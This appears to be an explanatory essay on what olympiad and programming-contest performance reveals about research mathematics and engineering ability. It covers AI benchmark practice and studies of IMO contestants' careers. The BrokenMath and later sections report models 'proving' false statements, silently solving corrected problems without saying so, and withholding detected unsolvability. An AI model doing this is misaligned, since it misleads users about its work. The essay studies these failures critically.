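# What contest performance reveals about research mathematics and software engineering ability

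## What do contests, research mathematics and software engineering each ask of a solver?

Mathematics olympiads and programming contests give contestants, mostly school and university students, a limited time to work on short problems that the organisers have already solved. Universities and technology firms have long recruited medallists. More recently, AI developers have given the same problems to language models and published the scores as evidence of what the models can do. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *FAIR*, call a model's rating on Codeforces, an online contest site, the de facto gold standard for its programming ability.

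People are interested in contest scores mainly for what they might imply about other work, especially proving new theorems and maintaining large software systems. That work only partly resembles a contest.

### Mathematics contests

A contest problem is short and self-contained, written for a timed competition, and has a solution its setters already know. The best-known contest is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which began in Romania in 1959 with seven countries and now draws teams of up to six secondary-school students from more than 110. According to the IMO, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. Each solution earns between 0 and 7 points, for a maximum total of 42. Full marks require a complete and correct proof, but partial progress can earn some points. About half of the more than 600 contestants win medals, but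 only a few solve all six problems, and in some years nobody does.

Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), countries propose problems with solutions, and the problems should be new and stay within pre-university mathematics. A committee makes a shortlist, and the team leaders, sitting as a jury, choose six problems from it. Contestants may use pens, rulers and compasses, but no books or calculators. They therefore know that each problem can be solved with those tools in the time allowed, whereas researchers have no such guarantee for an open question. Grading takes a lot of skilled labour because team leaders and a separate group of coordinators mark each script independently against an approved scheme, then meet to agree on the score.

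A classic problem in the style of an olympiad, though easier than most, is to show that among any six people there are either three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Any one of the six either knows at least three of the others or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose she knows three. If any two of those know each other, they and she are three people who all know each other. If no two do, the three of them are all strangers. If she is instead a stranger to three, the same argument works with "know each other" and "are strangers" swapped. The proof needs no advanced mathematics, only the idea of starting from one person and counting.

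Final-answer contests don't require students to prove their answers. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a step towards selection for the US olympiad team, the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) gives students three hours to answer 15 questions. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark the paper instantly. The score is the number of correct answers, with no partial credit and no penalty for wrong ones (MAA, 2008). A student who noticed a pattern in small cases and trusted it therefore gets the same credit for a correct answer as one who proved the result.

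### Programming contests

In a programming contest the solution is a program. The organisers grade it by running it on hidden tests, which are inputs the contestant does not see, and checking its output, running time and memory use. Take the task of finding the two closest values in a list of 200,000 numbers. Comparing every pair gives the right answer but takes about 20 billion comparisons. Sorting the list takes a few million steps and puts the two closest values next to each other. With a time limit of a second or two, only the program that sorts finishes in time. Many contest tasks are harder versions of this one. The obvious method is correct but too slow, so the contestant has to find a better one and write it without mistakes.

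The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the school-level programming contest. Contestants work alone on three tasks a day for two days, with five hours each day and up to 100 points per task. The 2026 rules divide every task into subtasks. A program's score on a subtask is normally its lowest score on any of that subtask's tests, so failing one test can lose all the subtask's points. But contestants may submit up to 50 programs per task and keep their best result on each subtask. After each submission they learn whether the program was wrong or too slow, but not on which input.

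In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours and face ten or more problems. The judges solve every problem beforehand, and they accept or reject each program with no partial credit. ICPC ranks teams by the number of problems solved and then by time. Each rejected attempt at a problem the team later solves adds 20 minutes, so wrong guesses can lower a team's rank.

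Codeforces runs shorter rounds online. Under the default rules posted by the site's founder, MikeMirzayanov, contestants have two hours to solve five problems, and each program must fit in a single file. During the round they see results on only a few preliminary tests. The full set runs afterwards, so a program that passed the preliminary tests can still fail. The site also rates each user, much as chess federations rate players. Pan and colleagues list tiers ranging from "Newbie", for ratings below 1200, to "Legendary Grandmaster", for ratings of 3000 or more.

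### A day of research and a day of engineering

By 2024 mathematicians had shown that the smallest group guaranteed to include five mutual acquaintances or five mutual strangers has from 43 to 46 people, but they had not found the exact number. A mathematician working on this problem might spend the morning reading a new paper to see whether its method could lower the upper figure. She guesses at an intermediate result that would lower it, tries to prove it until noon, then runs a computer search of small cases and finds a counterexample. The counterexample doesn't rule out a weaker version, and a colleague from another field says he has seen something like it under a different name. By evening she has proved nothing and is working on a different question from the one she started with.

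*AI for Mathematics* (Ju and Dong, 2026) describes making conjectures as a slow cycle in which mathematicians hypothesise a relationship, attempt a proof and refine the idea. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, says useful work requires, among other things, learning other fields and their tools, asking questions and talking to other mathematicians, almost none of which a contestant can do in an exam hall.

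The engineer's day, also imaginary, starts with a complaint that some customers' invoices are off by a cent. The company's code runs to several thousand files, most of which she has never read. She spends two hours reproducing the error and another hour tracing it to a rounding function that forty other parts of the system also use. Changing the function would fix the invoices but might break the tax reports, so she asks the team that owns those reports and learns that they depend on the function's odd behaviour. She writes six new lines, all easy for a contest programmer, that leave the old function unchanged. She then adds a test and runs the existing ones. A reviewer asks for a clearer name. The company releases the change to a small share of customers first, in case she has missed something.

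Both people spent much of the day working out what the problem was. A problem is well-posed when its statement determines what counts as a correct answer, and contest setters work hard to write well-posed problems. The invoice complaint became well-posed only after the engineer talked to the tax team.

The contrast is easy to exaggerate, at least for mathematics. In *Problem Solving and Research*, Khovanova and Stanley (2009) answer "Yes and no" to the question of whether research differs from problem solving, since many mathematicians continue to solve problems as their research, as Paul Erdős did. Smirnov (2011), in *How do Research Problems Compare with IMO Problems?*, also finds both similarities and differences, using examples based on games and graph colourings. Gowers (2011), in *How do IMO Problems Compare with Research Problems?*, emphasises the differences more. Most research problems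 involve university-level concepts that the IMO excludes, but he holds that the more fundamental differences have nothing to do with subject matter. He argues this with examples from Ramsey theory, the field that includes the puzzle about acquaintances and strangers, because it has supplied both olympiad and research problems.

### Two ladders

Ramsey theory also has problems that fall between contest problems and open problems. The question about six people is a contest problem. A harder question asks for the smallest gathering that guarantees four mutual acquaintances or five mutual strangers. Mathematicians established in 1995, with a great deal of computation, that the answer is 25. This is a research-level problem with a known answer. It needs specialist mathematics, but whoever poses it already has the solution and can mark a reply right or wrong. (For a test of AI systems, the poser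 would choose something unpublished.) The version with five acquaintances or five strangers was an open problem in 2024, meaning a question to which nobody has a published answer when it is posed. An open problem has no answer key, so somebody has to check the argument itself.

Coding tasks form a similar ladder. At the bottom is the contest program, which the solver writes from an empty file. Next is the repository-level task, named after the collection of files that holds a project's code. The solver has to find and change the right parts of code that other people wrote, as in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real issues on the code-sharing site GitHub. The engineer did a task like this in the middle of her day. At the top is work inside an organisation, which includes everything around that task: deciding that the complaint deserved attention, negotiating with the tax team, getting through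 review and answering for the result a month later.

### Why contests became AI benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Researchers first measured coding ability with benchmarks of short Python exercises, such as HumanEval and MBPP. As models improved, these benchmarks became saturated, meaning the best systems scored too high for the benchmarks to distinguish between them. In *LiveOIBench*, Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) attribute the shift to contest problems to this saturation, and say these problems appeal to researchers because they are complex and their solutions are easy to check.

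Contests also produce new problems every year, which helps testers avoid contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data. A model that has read the solution may only be recalling it. Pan and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that GPT-4, an OpenAI model of 2023, did significantly worse on Codeforces problems released after 2022, which suggests that it had memorised some of the earlier ones. Zou and colleagues therefore took their 403 problems only from contests held in 2023 or later. This protection is temporary, because a model trained in 2026 may well have seen the solutions to a 2023 contest, and testers then need a newer one.

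Contests also come with human scores. Zou and colleagues gathered the official results of 72 contests in 14 informatics olympiads to report what share of the human contestants a model beat and whether its points would have earned a medal. Few other programming tests have records of thousands of motivated people trying the same questions under the same time limit.

Automatic grading is less reliable without the official tests. Codeforces does not release its full hidden tests, so people who build benchmarks from its problems often write substitutes, and these accept some incorrect programs. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier effort that added more than 200 tests per problem and still had a false-positive rate of nearly 50%. They instead used olympiads that publish their official tests. Proof contests such as the IMO take much more work to grade, which helps to explain the appeal of AIME, where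 marking a paper means checking 15 integers against the answer key.

A score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. Zou and colleagues had each model write eight programs for every problem and counted only the best, which can raise scores considerably. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Pan and colleagues object that penalties in real contests discourage this sort of guessing. Their objection is strong for ICPC, where each rejected program adds a 20-minute penalty, but weaker for the IOI, where a contestant can submit 50 times per task without penalty.

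### Ranking, level and transfer

Chen (2016), in *against the research vs olympiads mantra*, responds to the common remark that olympiads are very different from research. "It's true," he writes. "And I wish people would stop saying it." He compares the two to ping-pong and tennis. Someone very good at one will probably be better than average at the other, but not world-class. The analogy includes a claim about relative skill and a claim about absolute skill, which people who argue about contest scores often confuse.

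One could draw three separate inferences from contests about research mathematics or software engineering. *Ranking* is the inference that solvers who do better at contests also do better at the other work. *Level* is the inference that a contest score shows what standard a solver has reached in that work, for instance that a gold medal means professional competence. *Transfer* is the inference that getting better at contests makes a solver better at that work.

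Suppose three hypothetical models, A, B and C, solve 30%, 60% and 90% of a set of contest problems, and 5%, 10% and 15% of a set of repository-level tasks. The contest scores correctly predict the models' ranking on repository tasks, but not their level of performance. Anyone who expected C to solve 90% of the repository tasks would be wrong by a factor of six. If C's developer then trained it on many more contest problems, and its contest score rose to 97% while its repository score stayed at 15%, transfer would have failed even though the ranking was unchanged. C may originally have beaten A and B on both tests because it was a larger model with more training of every kind.

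The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). With *n* models and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's places on the two tests. For A, B and C, every *d* is zero and the coefficient is 1. In a small sample like this, adding one specialized model can change the coefficient greatly. Suppose a fourth model, D, was trained for little besides contests and solves 99% of the contest problems but 3% of the repository tasks. D is first on one list and last on the other, and each other model's places now differ by one, so the squared differences add up to 12 and the coefficient drops to −0.2.

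A contest score can also indicate a model's level of ability in other work even when it doesn't rank models correctly. If ten models all scored about 90% on contests and all did repository work to a professional standard, a score of 90% would be a fair sign of that standard. This would be true even if the small differences among the ten scores didn't predict which model was the best engineer.

Each inference needs different evidence. Testing ranking requires scores from many solvers on both contests and the other work. Testing level requires measuring performance on the other work directly, on a scale that is meaningful for that work. The natural test of transfer is to train a model on contest problems, keep everything else the same, and measure how its other abilities change.

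## What does a contest problem guarantee that a research problem does not?

How far these inferences hold for mathematics depends partly on how much work the problem setters have already done for the contestant. Before reading the problem, she can assume that it has a solution, that the solution can be found in the time allowed, that familiar elementary methods are enough, that the statement is correct and complete, and that each condition is probably there for a reason. The first three assumptions make up the solvability guarantee. A researcher may have good reasons to believe some of these things about a problem, but rarely has someone else's assurance that they are true.

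### How each guarantee guides a search

A contestant knows that a solution exists, so she can blame every failure on her approach and try another. A researcher whose tenth approach fails also has to consider that the problem may have no solution.

Contestants can also infer from the time limit that a problem has a fairly short solution. At the IMO they have an average of an hour and a half per problem, so a contestant whose argument has split into forty cases suspects that she has missed a shortcut. For an open question, forty cases might be the shortest proof there is. The proof of how many people are needed to guarantee four mutual acquaintances or five mutual strangers took a great deal of computation, and there was no guarantee that a simpler one existed.

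The restriction to elementary methods narrows the search further, because a stuck contestant knows that the missing idea is somewhere in the syllabus. In research, the right tools may not exist yet. Khovanova and Stanley call Andrew Wiles perhaps the ultimate mathematical problem solver, but add that he could not have proved Fermat's last theorem without the many theories that others had developed. The tools may also exist without any one person knowing them all. Hindman, in *Algebra in the Space of Ultrafilters and Ramsey Theory*, recalls gaining some fame for "a difficult and complicated proof of an easy theorem". The theorem had an easy proof that combined several facts. Many people knew each fact, but nobody at the time knew all of them.

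Elementary methods are sometimes enough in research. *Sums and products*, a chapter of lecture notes on Ramsey theory, presents a theorem that Moreira proved in 2016. It states that any colouring of the positive whole numbers with finitely many colours has infinitely many pairs *x* and *y* for which *x*, *x* + *y* and *xy* all have the same colour. The notes describe the theorem as rather hard and the proof as completely elementary. But before the proof was found, mathematicians had no guarantee that an elementary one existed.

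In a problem from the 2001 IMO, a contestant can infer something about the proof from what the statement leaves out. The problem describes a contest with 21 girls and 21 boys. Each student solves at most six questions, and for every girl and every boy there is at least one question that both solved. The task is to prove that some question was solved by at least three girls and at least three boys. IMOF's *Sample Problems*, a page from the IMO Foundation, warns that readers may wrongly assume this contest has six questions, as the IMO does. The statement doesn't give the number of questions, so a contestant who trusts the statement to be complete can conclude that her proof won't need it.

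The number 21 is a stronger clue. For each pair of a girl and a boy, choose one question that both solved. Consider a girl's chosen questions that at most two boys solved. She can't have six of these, since they would cover at most 12 of the 21 boys, so she has at most five, covering at most 10 boys. She therefore shares a question that at least three boys solved with each of the other 11 or more boys. Over all the girls, this gives at least 21 × 11 = 231 pairs. The same argument with girls and boys exchanged gives at least 231 pairs whose question at least three girls solved. The two groups total at least 462, but there are only 441 pairs, so some pair belongs to both groups, and at least three girls and at least three boys solved its question. With 20 girls and 20 boys, the two groups could have 200 pairs each out of 400, so they need not overlap, and the claim is false. A contestant who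 asks why the setters chose 21 has made good progress towards a proof. In research, a condition may be there only because the author's method required it.

### When to give up

The solvability guarantee also changes what a solver should conclude from failure. Suppose that when a solution is within a solver's reach, she finds it at a constant rate of *λ* = 0.3 per hour, which takes her 3 hours 20 minutes on average. In a very short time *h*, she fails with probability 1 − *λh*. There are *t*/*h* such intervals in *t* hours, so the probability that she still has no solution after *t* hours is (1 − *λh*)^(*t*/*h*), which approaches *e*^(−*λt*) as *h* shrinks.

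Let *p* be the probability, before she starts, that a solution is within reach. After *t* fruitless hours, either she has missed a solution within reach, which had probability *p* × *e*^(−*λt*), or there was none, which had probability 1 − *p*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a solution is within reach is now

*p* × *e*^(−*λt*) / (*p* × *e*^(−*λt*) + 1 − *p*).

For a contestant with a full guarantee, *p* = 1 and the fraction stays at 1 however long she fails. If she spends a whole IMO day of 4.5 hours on one problem without solving it, she has been unlucky (the chance was *e*^(−1.35), or 26%), but she has no reason to doubt that the solution is there. For a researcher who began with *p* = 0.2, the same 4.5 hours of failure reduce the numerator to 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 and the fraction to 0.052 / 0.852, or about 0.06. Her chance of succeeding in the next hour has fallen from 5.2% to 1.6%,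 and she may well do better to spend that hour on a different question.

The constant rate is a simplification. If the solver learns from each failed attempt, her rate rises and failure is weaker evidence. The setters also guarantee only that some contestants can solve the problem, so a contestant who fails still gets evidence about her own ability. If she initially thinks her rate is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.03 per hour, 4.5 hours without a solution reduce the probability of the higher rate to 0.23.

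### Proving or refuting

A researcher often doesn't know whether to look for a proof or a counterexample. Suppose that a statement is equally likely to be true or false, that whichever of the two exists is certainly within reach, and that the solver finds it at a rate of 0.3 per hour while looking for it. Someone who knows which one to look for has a 74% chance of finding it in 4.5 hours. Someone who divides her time equally between them works at an effective rate of 0.15 per hour, so her chance is 49% and her average time doubles to 6 hours 40 minutes. If the probability that anything is within reach is again only 0.2, her chance falls to about 10%. Trying only to prove the statement doesn't avoid the problem. After 4.5 hours without a proof, the probability that the statement is true has dropped from 0.5 to 0.21, and she should have switched to looking for a counterexample long before.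 These figures somewhat understate her chances, because the point at which a proof breaks down often suggests where to look for a counterexample.

Contest wording usually removes the choice of what to prove. *Mathellaneous*, a column in a mathematics gazette, strengthens the puzzle about six people by asking for a proof that there are always at least two different trios of mutual acquaintances or mutual strangers. The contestant knows from the wording that this is true. Someone wondering how many such trios there must be would have to find the number first. She might try two groups of three, in which people know everyone in their own group and nobody in the other. That arrangement has exactly two such trios, so she would know not to try to prove that there are always at least three.

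### One problem on both sides

Gowers and Smirnov both wrote their essays for *An Invitation to Mathematics: From Competitions to Research*. According to Cut the Knot's review, the book grew out of the fiftieth IMO in 2009, where they and four other former gold medallists gave talks. Gowers compares contest and research problems through Ramsey theory, while Smirnov uses games on graphs, which are networks of points and lines. One of these games has been both a contest problem and a research problem.

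He encountered the problem as a contestant in 1986. Five integers with a positive sum are at the corners of a pentagon. If one of them, *y*, is negative, the player may add *y* to both neighbours and then change *y* to −*y*. Contestants had to determine whether the game always ends. For example, the numbers might be 1, −2, 3, 0, 0, read around the pentagon. Choosing −2 gives −1, 2, 1, 0, 0. The next moves give 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, then 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, then 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and no negative number is left.

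Here the wording didn't tell contestants whether to prove or refute, but they had other help. *The Pentagon Problem* (Baker, 2014) reproduces a passage in which Smirnov says it is almost immediately clear that one should look for a positive whole number, computed from the position, that decreases with every move. One such number is the sum of the squared differences between the values at the five pairs of non-adjacent corners. In the example it goes from 22 to 14, 10, 6 and 2. In general, if the five integers sum to *s*, a move at *y* changes the number by 2*ys*, which is negative. A whole number that can't go below zero can't decrease forever, so the game ends.

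Wegert and Reiher's *Relaxation Procedures on Graphs* reports that eleven contestants solved the problem and that all but one used this sum of squares. It was enough for the contest, but the obvious version of it fails on a square. If the corners hold −1, 3, −5, 4, a move at −5 gives −1, −2, 5, −1, and the sum of the squared differences between opposite corners rises from 17 to 37. The eleventh contestant, Joseph Keane, won a special prize for using absolute values of sums of neighbouring numbers, which works for every polygon. Wegert and Reiher show that his approach also works for real numbers. The contest problem therefore specified integers for the sake of the standard proof, although the result holds without that condition.

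The problem came from research and led to more research. Wegert, who proposed it for the contest, had found it while studying an old question about reflecting parts of polygons. Akiyama, Hosono and Urabe later conjectured that a more general game always ends on regular graphs, where every point has the same number of neighbours. If a point with *m* neighbours holds a negative number *x*, the player adds 2*x*/*m* to each neighbour and changes *x* to −*x*. On a pentagon, *m* is 2 and this is the contest game. With three neighbours, fractions appear, and the last step of the contestants' proof fails because a positive quantity can decrease forever by smaller and smaller amounts. Wegert and Reiher proved that the game ends on any connected graph, regular or not.

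Mathematicians also found questions nobody had asked in 1986. Baker gives an argument by Bernard Chazelle showing that the player's choices affect neither the number of moves nor the final position. Qëndrim Gashi used Shahar Mozes's version of the game to prove a conjecture in algebra. Smirnov counts more than a dozen research papers on versions of the game, and says that such links between fields often go unnoticed in competitions. A contestant who had noticed one would have earned no extra points.

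### Riehl's objection

When OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal scores on the 2025 IMO, Emily Riehl (2025), in *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*, replied in Scientific American that a research problem can take "nine years, rather than nine hours". Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, also quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and found himself "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". (She has a separate complaint about fairness, since developers may let a model write several solutions and submit the best.)

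Buzzard's experience is good evidence about eighteen-year-olds but may be weaker evidence about language models. He mostly lacked knowledge, and a model trained on much of the published literature may lack less of it. Riehl tests models directly by asking them whether a technical conjecture is true, a question without a contest problem's guarantees. She finds that their answers tend to be right on standard topics and subtly wrong at the research frontier. Every model's answer contained the same false assumption about how one construction behaves in infinite-dimensional category theory, her own field.

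That is one expert's experience with mid-2025 models, and their successors are much stronger. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the group that runs the MathArena evaluation platform, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 US olympiad and 74% on research-level questions. But Riehl's remedy doesn't depend on how strong the model is. She wants AI-generated proofs to be written in a form that can be verified by a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. She notes that a person would still need to understand the terms in the theorem. The program can confirm that a proof establishes the statement it is given, but a person has to judge whether that statement is the one the mathematician meant.

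### What models do with flawed problems

Researchers can test whether models rely on these guarantees by breaking them. For *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) started with more than 600 problems from high-school competitions held that year. A model used each problem's correct solution to write a plausible but false version, and an IMO medallist on the team checked and refined the results, leaving 504. One original problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The altered version was to prove that the difference is 40, which is false. A panel of model judges, which agreed with human labels on 95% of a sample, decided whether each answer identified the error or "proved" the false statement.

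GPT-5 did best but still produced a proof of the false statement 29.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Models that solved more of the original problems generally accepted fewer false ones (a correlation of −0.62), but DeepSeek-V3.1 had the third-highest score on the originals and the worst on the altered versions. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original and 47.7% when it couldn't. This weakness matters in research, where mathematicians most want help with problems they can't solve themselves.

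The wording of the task accounts for part of this, since a student told to prove something in an exam would trust the statement too. When Petrov and colleagues told models to check the statement before solving it, the rate at which DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted false statements fell by 34.1 points, though mostly because it solved a corrected version of the problem without saying so. Models were no more careful when the experimenters made it look as if the model had proposed the false theorem itself, and their rates rose by up to 15.6 points. Petrov and colleagues also trained a small model on good responses to altered problems, which reduced its rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%. Practice on contest problems would be a natural explanation for the habit, since nearly every such problem has a solution, but they did not test this.

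*BrokenMath* covers problems only up to undergraduate level. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, the MathArena group built a research-level counterpart, BrokenArXiv, from 87 false statements based on papers from early 2026. In the same paper that records the 98% score on the US olympiad, they report that models "frequently claim to prove false statements" and list this among the main remaining weaknesses.

A false statement is still well-posed, because a disproof settles it. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes 99 problems that are not well-posed, with contradictory conditions, missing assumptions or no unique answer. Mathematicians wrote new problems with full solutions for the benchmark, and these 99 are submissions that reviewers rejected, so they also show how easily capable people write flawed statements when no olympiad jury checks them. A model gets credit only if it diagnoses the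 flaw. The benchmark also has two sets of sound problems. The "Mini" set runs from olympiad to early graduate level, and the harder "Challenge" set is at graduate level and close to research. The scores below are for six of the eleven models, averaged over three attempts.

| Model | Mini | Challenge | Flawed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 71.7% | 30.4% | 41.4% |
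| GLM-5 | 63.1% | 9.6% | 49.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 11.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.2% | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | 10.4% | 26.6% |

No model reached 50% on the flawed problems. The eleven models ranked in nearly the same order on Mini as on Challenge, with a Spearman coefficient of 0.89. Between Mini and the flawed problems, the coefficient was only 0.40, which is too low to rule out chance with eleven models. So scores on olympiad-type problems were a good guide to how these models ranked on harder problems with sound statements, but a much weaker guide to which models would notice an unsound statement. GLM-5, which did best on the flawed problems, diagnosed the flaw in at least one of three attempts on 74% of them, so it often found a flaw on one attempt and missed it on another.

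*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites earlier analyses suggesting that models often have internal information that a problem is unsolvable but leave it out of their answers. The study looks for separate patterns in a model's internal activity for recognising that a problem is unsolvable and for stating it, and finds that the answer typically follows the second. If that is right, part of the remedy is to get models to report what they have already detected.

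Refusing to answer is not always the best response, either. *FlowEdit* (2026) argues that a problem with conflicting conditions usually has several answers, one for each consistent subset of the conditions. Suppose somebody asks for the perimeter of a rectangle with sides 3 and 4 and area 15. Dropping the area gives 14, dropping the side of 4 gives 16, and dropping the side of 3 gives 15.5. A useful colleague would list these answers and ask which condition was wrong, much as the engineer with the invoices had to ask the tax team what it relied on.

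### Lemmas and the difference of degree

One reply is that mathematicians rarely attack a famous open problem directly. They break it into lemmas, smaller statements that support the larger proof, and a good lemma looks much like a contest problem. *LemmaBench* (Peyronnet, Gloeckle and Hayat, 2026) builds a benchmark on this resemblance, using software to extract lemmas from recent papers and rewrite them as self-contained statements. The best model tested proved 40.8% of them at the first attempt.

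The stopping calculation supports the reply. A mathematician who has designed a lemma carefully may be 90% sure that a proof is within reach. After 4.5 hours without success, the formula still puts the probability at 70%, so she has good reason to carry on, much as a contestant would. On this view, a contest problem is the limiting case, with *p* equal to 1, and research problems have various lower values of *p*.

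But published lemmas make research look closer to that limit than it is, because the false ones never reached print and authors have often adjusted the hypotheses of the rest until the proofs worked. Even so, Peyronnet and colleagues had to add missing assumptions and definitions before a model could attempt the lemmas in isolation. A mathematician mid-project has to decide which assumptions to write down, and may find after a week that the lemma needs another.

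## Do contest results predict how people do later in research and at work?

The same people may be good at both contest problems and research problems, even though the problems differ in all these ways. To find out, Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, traced what became of the 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000.

The two economists looked up each contestant in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer-run register of doctorates, and in MathSciNet, a database of mathematics publications and citations. They also checked who had won a Fields Medal, awarded to mathematicians aged 40 or younger, and who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, which is considered an honour. About 22% of the contestants had earned a doctorate in mathematics, 1% had spoken at the congress and 0.2%, or roughly nine people, had won a Fields Medal.

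*Talent matters* (2018), an earlier draft of the study, reports that twelve of the 22 people who won Fields Medals from 1994 to 2014 were former IMO medallists. That share is striking, but it doesn't show how often people who do well at the IMO become great mathematicians. Measuring that requires starting from the contestants.

### What a point was worth

Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants, controlling for country and year of competition. Each extra point, out of 42, was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of a mathematics doctorate, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations (4.5% in the 2018 draft). A ten-point difference, slightly less than one standard deviation, compounds to about 30% more publications and more than 50% more citations. Points on the harder problems were better predictors than points on the easier ones.

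Individuals varied widely around these averages. According to *Talent matters*, scores alone explained only about 8% of the variation in doctorates, publications and citations, a correlation of about 0.28. If scores and research output both followed bell curves, the higher scorer of two random contestants would have the better research record about 59% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because publication counts are far from bell-shaped. The correlation would probably be higher in a broader group, because everyone at the IMO has already passed a national selection.

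Career choice explains some of the scatter, since a contestant who became a surgeon probably published no mathematics. But even among the 1,023 contestants with mathematics doctorates, each additional point was associated with 2% more publications and 4% more citations, which suggests that the link doesn't exist only because high scorers were keener to become mathematicians. The link was weaker but still positive among people who competed in the same year and earned doctorates at the same university.

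Agarwal and Gaule also found that an IMO gold medallist with a mathematics doctorate was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a doctorate from a top-ten programme. The gaps in publications and citations were much smaller. The ratio of fifty is uncertain, because the study had only 145 such gold medallists and no more than a handful of Fields medallists among them. The 2018 draft put it at roughly a hundred. The Fields Medal's age limit also favours people who, like IMO medallists, were good at mathematics early.

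### The medal and the ability behind it

A high score could help a career without measuring anything useful for research, because a gold medal looks good on a university application and may persuade its owner to stay in mathematics. *Talent matters* tests this with the medal cut-offs. In 2000, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 earned silver, and contestants didn't know the cut-offs while they were solving the problems. People who scored 29 and 30 should therefore be almost equally able on average, but only those with 30 received gold. Later achievement should jump at the cut-off if the medal itself helped careers, and rise smoothly through it if only the ability behind the score mattered.

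The economists took contestants within five points of a gold, silver or bronze cut-off, fitted a straight line on each side and measured the gap between the lines at the cut-off. The gap was close to zero and not statistically significant for doctorates, doctorates from top-ten universities, publications and citations. Among gold medallists, those with more points still did better on all four measures. So the score seems to have predicted research success because of what it measured rather than because the medal itself helped.

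This comparison isolates the effect of the medal from that of training for the IMO and competing there, which everyone in it had done and which may have helped them all. In a study of mathematics teachers in the United States, Calaway finds that teachers who organise clubs and competitions cause exceptional students to win honours, attend selective universities and study scientific subjects. That effect comes from the teacher and the club as well as from the contest problems.

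The ability that a contest score measures also depends on practice. Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean a teenager's capacity to solve problems, whatever mix of aptitude and training produced it. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (2026), they randomly assigned 620 gifted students from 44 countries to either an 18-week course in advanced combinatorics or independent study. Among the students who later competed at the IMO, those assigned to the course did better on the combinatorics problems. Two contestants can therefore reach the same score with different amounts of help.

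### The same score in different countries

Agarwal and Gaule found that contestants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than contestants from rich countries with the same score. That gap is as large as the one between contestants whose scores differed by 14 points. They also report that contestants from low-income countries had 34% fewer publications and 56% fewer citations. They read those percentages directly from coefficients on a logarithmic scale, which exaggerates large differences, but an exact conversion still gives about 29% and 43%.

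Lack of opportunity is the obvious explanation. In a 2025 article for the IMF, the two economists suggest that these medallists may lack access to top universities, institutional support and global networks. Money may also draw them into other careers. The 2020 study also raises the possibility that contestants from poorer countries train harder for the IMO and so have less mathematical ability than their scores indicate. But Agarwal and Gaule point out that training camps and materials are presumably better in rich countries, which would make the scores understate the ability of contestants from poorer ones.

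One result in *Talent matters* supports the explanation that contestants from poorer countries had fewer opportunities. Among contestants who earned doctorates, the differences in publications and citations between country groups were not statistically significant, so most of the gap seems to come from who earned a doctorate. This evidence isn't conclusive, because if fewer contestants from poor countries earned doctorates, those who did may have been unusually strong. Still, contestants with the same score produced very different amounts of research in different countries, so the score is a poor measure of the level anyone will reach.

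### Prizes across five olympiads

In *Finding Young Einsteins*, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) extended the work to the olympiads in physics, chemistry, biology and informatics. They listed 37,244 people who had competed in the five olympiads since 1959, and searched that list for the winners of 126 scientific awards from 2010 to 2023. The awards included the Nobel Prizes, the Fields Medal and the Turing Award in computer science. Former olympiad contestants had won about 5% of the prizes, and IMO contestants had won 82% of those.

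The study compares medallists with undergraduates from ten leading universities. The figures below show roughly how many times as likely a medallist was to win a major prize.

| Medal | Mathematics (IMO) | Informatics (IOI) |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 70 | 17 |
| Silver | 24 | 4 |
| Bronze | 9 | 6 |

About one IMO gold medallist in 56 won such a prize. The comparison with universities favours the olympiads, because the universities' totals include students of every subject, many of whom never considered a scientific career. Comparing medallists with mathematics students at the same universities would have been a stricter test. IOI contestants won only ten prizes altogether, which is too few to conclude from the informatics column that bronze medallists do better than silver medallists.

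An updated abstract by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2025) gives higher figures, with Olympiad medallists winning 10% of the most prestigious prizes and 3 in 100 IMO gold medallists winning one. Because the estimates changed this much between versions, their direction is more reliable than their size.

Informatics contestants were also less likely to become researchers. Of the top 100 scorers at the 2000 IOI, 46% earned doctorates, compared with 65% at that year's IMO. Many of the others may have become excellent engineers, but a study of prizes and doctorates would not distinguish them from contestants who never programmed again.

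### Norvig's remark about Google

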